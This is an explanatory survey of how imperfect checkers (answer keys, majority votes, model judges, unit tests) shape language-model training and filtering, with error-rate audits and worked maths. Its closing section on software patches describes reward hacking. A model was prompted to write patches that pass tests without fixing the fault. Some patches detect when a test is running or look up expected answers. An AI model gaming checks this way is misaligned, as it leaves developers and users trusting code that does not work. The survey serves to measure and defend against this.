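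Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, then used this generator's predictions to train a new model. Without a filter, the new model did worse than the generator even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. Other filters kept every correct prediction and a random share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the filter accepted slightly more than half of the wrong predictions.

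A stronger model was not always a better checker. Filtering Llama-2's news summaries with a Llama-3 model that wrote better summaries worked about as well as selecting them at random. Keeping the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability worked better, and the measured values of $p_\star$ gave the same ranking. Some of the gain may have come from the news articles, because Llama-2 had trained on only an eighth of them.

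### Repeated filtering by a biased checker

That theorem covers a single round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed the loop over many rounds in linear regression, where the task is to estimate the coefficients $\theta^\star$ in $y = x^\top\theta^\star + \text{noise}$. They fit a first estimate to a small set of real data and use it to generate new values of $y$. They then discard the points that the checker rejects, fit the next estimate to the rest, and repeat. The checker accepts a point if

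$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c,$$

which means that $y$ lies close enough to the prediction from the checker's own coefficients $\theta_c$. A smaller $r$ makes the checker stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the checker's bias.

The near-term gain comes from reducing variance. The first estimate is unreliable because it rests on few real data points. By discarding points far from $\theta_c$, the filter pulls the next estimate towards $\theta_c$, which helps if $\theta_c$ is close to the truth. With an unbiased checker, one round changes the expected squared error in each direction from $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ to approximately

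$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{m^2}{\mu^2} + \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\mu^2$ grows with the amount of real data, $n$ is the number of accepted synthetic points, and $m$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the filter. If $m$ is 0.8 and $n$ is very large, the error falls by 36%. A biased checker adds an error that more synthetic data can't remove.

In the long run, the bias decides the result. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

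$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le c^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise},$$

where $\hat\theta_k$ is the estimate after $k$ rounds. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted points per round grows without limit. The estimate then converges to the checker's coefficients $\theta_c$, whether or not they are correct. Strictness affects only the speed.

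Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's value is 11, the first estimate is 8, and each round halves the distance between the estimate and the checker's value. The next four estimates are 9.5, 10.25, 10.6 and 10.8, and later ones approach 11. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then climbs toward 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have a better model than one who continued.

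Yi and colleagues found that an image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits improved early and then plateaued. After 40 rounds with a checker trained on 60,000 real images, it reached an error score of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker checkers, the generator plateaued earlier or got worse. The improvement presumably came from the real images used to train the checker, since the loop made the generator much worse without a checker.

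### Random errors

The checker in the regression model always pulls in the same direction. Random errors have no direction, and repeated training treats them differently. Suppose a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong solutions and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, and nothing else about a solution affects its chances. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is $\rho^+$ for a wrong solution and $1-\rho^-$ for a correct one, or in one formula,

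$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*.$$

The first term is the same for every solution, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. This leaves the true reward multiplied by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is the acceptance rate for correct solutions minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If both error rates are $\varepsilon$, $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$, the factor by which randomly flipped labels shrank the expected update in Wilson and colleagues' analysis. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which, as Gupta and Joshi note, introduces a further factor.

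Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to a model over time. In their simplest version, a problem has one kind of correct solution and one kind of wrong one, and the share $w$ of wrong solutions follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong solutions die out. If $J$ is zero, the checker accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, and training has no systematic effect. If $J$ is negative, correct solutions die out.

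Under a majority vote, the direction of training depended on how often the model was already right. With an outside checker, the model's accuracy affects only the speed, unless the model never solves the problem and so has no correct solutions to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude that when $J$ is positive, the checker's errors change the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome. They estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. The slowdown can be greater near the end, because $w$ shrinks like $1/t$ if the checker rejects some correct solutions and like $1/t^2$ if it rejects none.

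They tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO and no drift penalty. They randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try.

| $J$ | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
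| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results confirm that the direction changes at zero, but training stopped while the settings were still too far apart to confirm that all runs with positive $J$ end at the same accuracy. The collapse at −0.1 is much larger than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that declining models wrote solutions that exceeded the length limit and automatically received no reward, which would have lowered $J$ further.

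The two settings with $J = 0.3$ show that false positives can do more harm than false negatives. The difference comes from $\sigma$ in the equation. When the model solves 12.8% of problems, a checker that accepts 30% of correct solutions and no wrong ones rarely gives a reward, so $\sigma$ is small. Dividing by it makes the push towards correct solutions more than twice as strong as with the other checker.

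### Blind spots

Most real checkers make consistent errors, so a test suite that passes a faulty program once will normally pass it every time. As an illustration, a model's solutions to a problem might at first be 40% correct, 2% wrong in a way that the checker always accepts, and 58% wrong in ways that it always catches. If each round refits the model perfectly, the model then produces the accepted solutions in the proportions in which they passed. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift has this same exact solution in the limit as the penalty goes to zero.

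One round leaves 40 correct solutions for every 2 wrong ones, so 95.2% are correct and 4.8% are wrong. The checker now accepts everything the model writes, and further rounds change nothing. If the checker also rejects 10% of correct solutions at random, each round divides the ratio of correct to wrong solutions by about 1.11. After $n$ rounds, the ratio of wrong to correct is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.9^{\,n}},$$

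which is 0.143 after ten rounds and makes 12.5% of all solutions wrong. For comparison, the first column of results below shows a checker that accepts the same share of wrong solutions in the first round (2 of 60, or 3.3%), but picks them at random every time.

| Rounds | Wrong share, random false positives | Wrong share, blind spot | Wrong share, blind spot and 10% random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
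| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| 10 | about 0% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| 30 | about 0% | 4.8% | 54% |

An audit before training would rate all three checkers highly, with $J$ at 0.97, 0.97 and 0.87. But after one round, the only wrong solutions left are those in the blind spot. The second and third checkers then have a false-positive rate of 100%, and their $J$ falls to 0 and −0.1 respectively. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes such a loop as a selection process that removes the errors a checker can detect and keeps the rest. Experiments with systematic errors show more varied results than this example. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), such errors delayed training, halted progress or led to collapse, depending on their type.

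Rewards alone may not reveal the decline. With the third checker, the share of solutions that pass rises from 90.5% after one round to 91.3% after ten, while the share that are correct falls from 94.7% to 87.5%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the observations available during training are not, in general, enough to detect errors that the checker accepts. They correct the update using separate audits of whether solutions are correct.

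### Resampling until a solution passes

False positives also limit a method that involves no training, in which a developer draws solutions until one passes. Let $s$ be the probability that a sample passes and $a$ the probability that it passes and is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the probability of obtaining a correct solution within $N$ attempts as

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

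More attempts make it more likely that some solution passes, but they don't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. The success rate therefore can't exceed $a/s$, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Suppose 5% of samples are correct and the checker accepts 90% of correct samples and 2% of wrong ones. Ten attempts then succeed 34% of the time, compared with 37% if the checker accepted no wrong samples. A hundred attempts succeed 70% of the time, compared with 99%. Tests with few attempts therefore barely reveal the effect of false positives. Even random false positives limit the success rate this way, because the model generating the solutions never changes.

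In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling on two sets of programming problems. They used the original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests as the standard of correctness. Among programs that passed the checker, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some weaker models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

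The risk that an accepted program is wrong also rises with each failed attempt, because a problem with failed attempts is more likely to be hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two levels of difficulty. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, and the model solves 87% of the easy problems and 13% of the hard ones on a given attempt. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By these figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time. If the first two attempts fail and the third passes, it is wrong 58% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in training data, where accepted solutions were more often wrong on problems that had needed more attempts before any solution passed.

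Many checkers give a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be. A stricter threshold usually lets through fewer wrong solutions but requires more samples. Dorner and colleagues relate the ceiling to the checker's ROC curve, which plots the share $T$ of correct solutions accepted against the share $F$ of wrong ones accepted as the threshold varies. If both shares fall smoothly to zero as the threshold rises, accuracy approaches

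$$\frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + 1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the accuracy of a single sample and $T'(0)$ the slope of the curve at its strict end. With a slope of 10, the ceiling is 87% for a model that is right 40% of the time and 34% for one that is right 5% of the time. If some threshold accepts correct solutions and no wrong ones, the ceiling is 100%.

Sampling with a small budget tests only the lenient end of the curve and reveals little about the strict end. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the same results at small budgets are compatible with eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%. On grade-school word problems, checkers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small budgets, but their results diverged as the number of samples grew.

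### Which assumptions fail in training

The equations for random errors use fixed error rates, but a checker's error rates depend on which model wrote the solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong solutions from a weaker generator and only 17% from a stronger one. A value of $J$ measured on the original model may therefore be far off later in training.

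Random errors can also change the final accuracy. When training penalizes drift from the original model, Rad and colleagues' equation has a stable point where some wrong solutions remain, and a smaller positive $J$ leaves more of them. But Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate, where $J$ is 0.4.

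The blind-spot example treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. In the example, the share of wrong solutions stays at 4.8% because correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward if the checker accepts them. But if one trick gets past the checker on many problems, the updates that favour it can add up across the batch. On problems the model can't yet solve, the trick may be the only thing that passes, so training would reinforce it and no correct solutions. The share of wrong solutions could then grow even if the checker never rejected a correct one.

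## Audits of answer checks, votes and model judges

To apply the theory to a real training loop, a developer needs to know the filter's error rates. Researchers measure these by running a filter on a fixed set of solutions and comparing its judgments with those of people or a stronger model. In mathematics, the measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as wrong. Checking against an answer key lets through very few wrong final answers, but it also lets through right answers reached through bad reasoning.

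### Matching answers against a key

Most training loops with an answer key use a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on solutions by a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each final answer matched the key, and it rarely disagreed with human annotators on 1,000 examples. Fewer than 1% of the answers that each checker accepted were wrong, a measure called the false-discovery rate.

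The few wrong answers that pass can follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the number in the answer key is 10,000 or more. A model that habitually miscounts by one would get the reward on every such problem. When the key itself is wrong, the checker also rewards one particular wrong answer, and it rejects the correct one. In a sample of questions that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

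Rule-based checkers reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested checkers that accepted 86% of correct answers on average, but only 78% on a harder set of problems. One of them accepted only 47% of correct answers to general science questions. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, partly because only the stronger models solved the problems with complicated answers.

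Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 solutions that another common checker had rejected. They had two language models recheck them and counted a rejection as false only if both models marked the answer correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of these confirmed 199. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

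The 38% is a share of rejected responses, not of all responses as the abstract of *TinyV* presents it. The false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, is much lower. Xu and colleagues drew four solutions for each of about 250,000 problems, or about a million in total. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all the solutions outside the 226,000 rejected ones, there were about 860,000 correct answers, and it rejected roughly 10% of them. Gupta and Joshi quote a similar figure from Cai and colleagues, whose rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500.

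Checkers reject correct answers more often on the hard problems that developers prefer for training. In runs on 5,000 such problems, Xu and colleagues found that about 20% of samples were correct answers that the checker had rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct solution to about half the problems in a batch. Rechecking the answers with language models lowered that share to 35%. The model had solved the 15% of problems that account for the difference at least once, but it learned nothing from them under GRPO, the training algorithm, because the checker had marked every answer wrong.

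These rejections are partly systematic. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites of the same answer. They also cite a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's failures on eight samples for the same problem. A correlation of 0 would mean the failures were unrelated, and 1 would mean the checker failed on all eight samples or none. Some of this correlation may reflect how difficult each problem is.

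### Right answers from bad reasoning

Someone has to read the solutions to check their reasoning. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* for Minerva, a model that Google trained on mathematical and scientific text. They read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 random problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, 8% had incorrect or incomplete reasoning. This is a false-discovery rate if "wrong" means flawed reasoning.

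| Difficulty level | Right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | under 5% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 30% |

The average is low because it weights each level by how often the model got the right answer, so the hardest level counts for little. Each level also has only 20 problems. Even if all 20 solutions at level 5 had the right answer, a 30% flaw rate would mean six flawed solutions, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 54%.

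Lewkowycz and colleagues also examined problems where the majority vote was wrong and only one of 256 samples had the right answer. They estimated that 30% of these correct samples used flawed reasoning. Correct samples this rare seem much less reliable than the average accepted solution.

Newer models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check each step of solutions by Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-Math models, ignoring slips that didn't affect the answer. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty. On AIME problems, it was higher for a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters than for a specialized Qwen model with 1.5 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made more logical errors. Drawing more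 samples and choosing among them with a reward model did not solve the problem of flawed reasoning.

One of the Llama model's solutions, to a problem about pairs of subsets, has seven steps with headings such as "Simplify the formula" and "Calculate the ratio". It never gives a formula for the sum or calculates the ratio, but it ends with the correct answer, 245. In another problem, a Qwen model had to find the whole-number part of $\sqrt[3]{4}+\sqrt[3]{2}+1$. It calculated the value as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but still got the correct answer, 3. Both solutions pass an answer-key check, although only the Qwen model used a sensible method.

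How a model can reach an answer like 245 without deriving it is the subject of Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Annotators sorted the flaws in its right-answer solutions into six types:

| Flaw | Count |
|---|---|
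| Uses an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero | 34 |
| Gets the right number from an invalid method by coincidence | 22 |
| Generalizes from a few cases without proof | 21 |
| "Miracle Step": produces a correct result with no derivation | 21 |
| Assumes something convenient that happens to be true | 18 |
| Makes an error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

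Mang and colleagues then made the model answer without reasoning and took its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Mang and colleagues consider it likely that the model had memorized some answers before this training and jumped to them when its derivation failed, but they have only a correlation to support this.

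They also tested stronger models on 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates of 14% to 48% almost certainly overstate how often those models reason badly in general, because the selection favours problems where a bad argument can lead to the right answer. But they do show that a larger model doesn't always avoid the smaller model's shortcuts.

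The AIME 2024 comparison avoids this selection. With 1,024 samples per problem, the small model found the right answer to about 58% of the problems, but it found a solution that Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged sound for only 26.7%. Gemini's verdicts agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of human experts. The model may therefore have produced no sound solution to roughly half of the problems it answered correctly.

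### Majority votes

For a vote, researchers usually report the share of problems on which the most common answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite rates of 25.85% for MATH-500 and 73.33% for AIME 2024 from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The rate depends on the model. On MATH-500, it was 33.6% for Zuo and colleagues' model before training and about 25% for the one that Wilson and colleagues trained. Minerva's votes were wrong on about 57% of MATH problems even with 256 samples. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 73.33% is 22 wrong votes, compared with 19 for Zuo and colleagues' model.

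These figures are per problem, but the model trains on individual solutions. At the start of Zuo and colleagues' run on AIME 2024, 37% of labels but 92% of rewards were correct, and these figures can be used to estimate the missing error rates. On average, 16.6% of samples were rewarded for giving the most common answer, and Gupta and Joshi report that 12.9% of the original model's answers were correct. Out of 1,000 samples, therefore, 129 were correct, the vote accepted 166, and 80 received the wrong reward.

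Let $W$ be the number of wrong samples that the vote accepted. It then accepted $166-W$ correct ones and rejected the other $129-(166-W) = W-37$. The two kinds of error add up to 80:

$$W + (W - 37) = 80, \qquad W \approx 58.$$

| Out of 1,000 samples | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 108 | 21 |
| Wrong final answer | 58 | 813 |

By this estimate, the vote accepted about 7% of wrong samples (58 of 871), but about 35% of the samples it accepted were wrong (58 of 166). The estimate is rough because the accuracy and the vote statistics may come from different samples. The share of accepted samples that were wrong would be about 44% if the model's accuracy was 10%, and about 26% if it was 16%.

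Correct answers tended to win by larger margins, so the false-discovery rate is lower than the 63% of votes that were wrong. A cap on accepted solutions per problem, like the one in ReST-EM, would remove much of this advantage.

### Confidence scores

Confidence scores are harder to audit because they have no false-positive rate until a developer chooses a threshold for accepting answers. Self-certainty training with GRPO has no fixed threshold, so a false-positive rate measured at any one threshold would not describe what the training reinforces.

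Researchers have compared ways of choosing one answer from many samples. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that taking the majority vote was much more accurate than choosing the solution that Minerva gave the highest probability. Huang, Block and colleagues found that probability was still usually a better guide than chance. Neither result gives the share of wrong solutions that a confidence reward would reinforce.

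Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards a related score with better measurements, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after its reasoning. On general questions, a correct solution outscored a wrong one about 90% of the time. If the scores for correct and wrong solutions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepted half of the correct solutions would accept about 3.5% of the wrong ones, and a threshold that accepted 90% of the correct solutions would accept about 30% of the wrong ones. But this score requires an answer key, so these results provide little evidence about the accuracy of confidence alone.

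### Model judges

A language model can also judge solutions, with or without the answer key. Judges with the key can recognize equivalent answers that a rule-based checker misses, but they often accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that a model-based verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on the same MATH-500 data where Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker produced no false positives. Gupta and Joshi don't give the denominators for these percentages.

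If 33.6% is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, then out of 1,000 samples of which 400 are correct, it would accept 335 correct and 202 wrong ones, so 38% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If only 50 were correct, it would accept 42 correct and 319 wrong ones, and 88% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Youden's index, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, would be about 0.50, compared with about 0.90 for the rule-based checker. Random errors at that level would only slow the training, but a judge's errors are unlikely to be random.

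Huang, Zeng and colleagues found fewer false positives. They gave several model judges only the answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted 59% of the correct answers, and 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3%, meaning that it accepted about 3% of the wrong answers it was given. Across all the judges tested, 10% to 34% of accepted answers were wrong, and the implied false-positive rates were between 2% and 6%.

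The audits used different judges and sets of answers, which could explain some of the disagreement. Their results would also be much closer if Cai and colleagues' 33.6% were a share of accepted answers. Not all learned judges lean towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the wrong solutions in that test were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to spot.

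Without an answer key, the judge has to work out whether the solution is right. The judge mentioned earlier, whose false-positive rate was 32% for a weaker generator and 83% for a stronger one, comes from *Variation in Verification*, which Gupta and Joshi summarize. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

This matters when the model improves over repeated rounds of training but the judge stays the same. Suppose the model's accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the judge's false-positive rate rises from 32% to 83%, and the judge accepts all correct solutions. At first, filtering cuts the share of wrong solutions from 60% to 32%, but later only from 20% to 17%. The training data is cleaner than before because the model improved, even though the judge now rejects a much smaller share of wrong solutions.

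Flawed reasoning behind a right answer is also hard for a judge to detect. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o performed poorly on 453 solutions that people had checked for such flaws. Mang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions a judge finds with the share of the solutions it flags that are actually flawed. A perfect judge scores 1. A 4-billion-parameter model given a list of common flaws scored 0.55. A similar model they trained to follow a marking scheme for each problem scored 0.69, and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90.

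A model judge with a low average error rate can still fail badly on particular kinds of wrong answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues replaced the answers to 471 problems with several kinds of junk, so every acceptance was a false positive. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7% of answers made of empty symbols, such as a single brace, and 30.2% of answers with a misleading preamble, such as an assurance that the answer is correct. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of each of the six main kinds of junk, but the mathematics model of the same size accepted 37.8% of one kind.

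Training a judge to be more accurate can make it accept more junk answers. After Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge for verification, it found more correct answers, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct, but it also accepted 35.0% of misleading preambles, up from 21.7%. The most robust judge gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and accepted at most 1.1% of the main kinds of junk. A test set would reveal these weaknesses only if it contained such answers.

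### Panels of judges

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test of nine language models on about 1,000 items, counting a model as wrong when its label differed from the reference. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The models also often made the same mistake on those 51 items, where "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the wrong labels.

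The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.391. For $k$ judges with an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With nine judges, this gives 2.18. If the correlation stayed the same, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent ones. Some of the 51 unanimous errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would make the judges look more correlated than they are. The test covered labelling rather than mathematics, where the correlation could differ.

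### Error rates compared

In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that were accepted, and the false-discovery rate is the share of accepted solutions that were wrong.

| Filter | Meaning of "wrong" | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate | Known or likely blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key with rule-based matching | Wrong final answer | 0% in one test on MATH-500 | Below 1% | Errors in the key; bugs in the comparison |
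| Answer key with rule-based matching | Flawed reasoning | Not measured | 8% on average and 30% at the hardest level for Minerva | Lucky errors, unproved assumptions, memorized answers |
| Majority vote | Wrong final answer | About 7% on AIME 2024 (estimate) | About 35% on AIME 2024 (estimate) | The model's most common mistake on each problem |
| Model's own confidence | Wrong final answer | Not measured | Not measured | Confident mistakes |
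| Model judge with the key | Wrong final answer | About 2–6% on answers that rules had not accepted (estimate); possibly 33.6% in another test | 10–34% on answers that rules had not accepted | Stray symbols, misleading preambles |
| Model judge without the key | Wrong solution | 32% for a weaker generator, 83% for a stronger one | Not measured | Plausible errors by strong models |
| Panel of nine model judges | Wrong label | Not measured | Not measured | Shared mistakes; all nine wrong on 5.1% of items |

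## Audits of unit tests and proof checkers

Programming problems rarely have an answer key, because two correct programs can look completely different. Developers instead use unit tests, and a program passes if it handles the few inputs they try, whatever it does with all the others. The function below should give free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more:

```python
def free_delivery(total):
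    return total > 50

assert free_delivery(80) == True
assert free_delivery(20) == False
assert free_delivery(49) == False
```

The program passes all three tests but refuses free delivery on an order of exactly 50 dollars, because the comparison should be `>=`. Any program with only this mistake will always pass these tests, so the mistake is a blind spot rather than a random error. A program is "wrong" if it doesn't behave as the task requires.

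### Adding more tests

The simplest audit adds tests and counts how many previously accepted programs fail them. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. For each task, they had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs, altered these automatically to produce up to 1,000 more, and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference solution. Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1.

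GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the tasks according to the original tests and 76.2% according to the extended ones. The original tests had accepted 145 of its programs, of which 20 were wrong, a false-discovery rate of 14%. In one task, a program must return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. Its output was correct on every original input, but wrong when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

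The choice of tests mattered more than their number. GPT-4's score fell to 78.7% with about 14 tests per task, including the originals, when Liu and colleagues added tests that caught other models' wrong programs. It fell only to 86.0% when they added tests to exercise every branch of the code. They also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One lacked a pair of brackets and treated 31 December 1999 as an invalid date. Tests generated from such a solution would reject correct programs, so they rewrote the reference solutions before generating tests.

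MBPP, a larger set of basic Python tasks, averages 3.1 tests per task, compared with 105.4 in its EvalPlus extension. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per task from a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones. These failures were concentrated in a minority of tasks, with none on 143 of the 216 tasks that Zhang compared.

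The extended tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extended ones during training, and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong (95% interval, 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because of faults in the extended tests, inputs that the task didn't allow, differences in convention, or time limits. The 15.3% figure therefore probably overstates how often MBPP's original tests accept a wrong program.

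### Patches for real software

SWE-bench Verified sets harder tasks, in which a model receives a report of a fault in a real software project and writes a patch (a set of code changes) that must pass the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 of these tasks and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan gave the model the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on further inputs to check that they behaved differently.

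Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). One of its patches returned the exact text that a test expected, and another changed the program's behaviour only when a particular test was running. The first version of the audit reported a rate of 28.6%, which Rajan lowered after finding that the supposedly wrong patches on three tasks were actually correct. Gupta and Joshi repeat nearly the original figure in their survey.

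The rate depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks with the reference patch and 32.0% without it. In the runs without it, the model's patch gave a different result on an input mentioned in the fault report for only 10.2% of tasks. The other differences may be harmless. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) recommends a similar search for flaws before training begins, using automatically altered answers.

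These percentages count tasks with at least one blind spot that an attacker can find. They don't measure how often a model that is trying to solve the task writes a wrong solution that passes because of a blind spot. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions that agents submitted to five benchmarks and that passed the official tests. For each solution, one model wrote new tests for requirements that the solution might violate, and the system kept only tests that the reference solution passed. A second model then checked that each test covered something the task required. By this standard, 34.4% of the accepted solutions were wrong.

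On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the accepted solutions, while Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong. Yet 542 of those 1,344 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which differences count as errors, although the two audits also covered different models and runs. Rajan's count is deliberately a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if two models and a stricter final review all rejected it.

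Rajan also audited three sets of training data. The developers of these sets had kept or rewarded each patch because it passed the tests, so the last column estimates the false-discovery rate of a filter that was actually used.

| Training set | Patches compared with the reference | Different result on an input from the fault report | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
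| R2E-Gym | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | Not reported | 2.3% |

The first two samples exclude patches identical to the reference, so the rates for the full sets are slightly lower. Language models made all the final judgments, and for SWE-smith, the rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across reviews. Some of the wrong patches were partial fixes, but others exploited the tests. One checked for the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the expected answers in a table.

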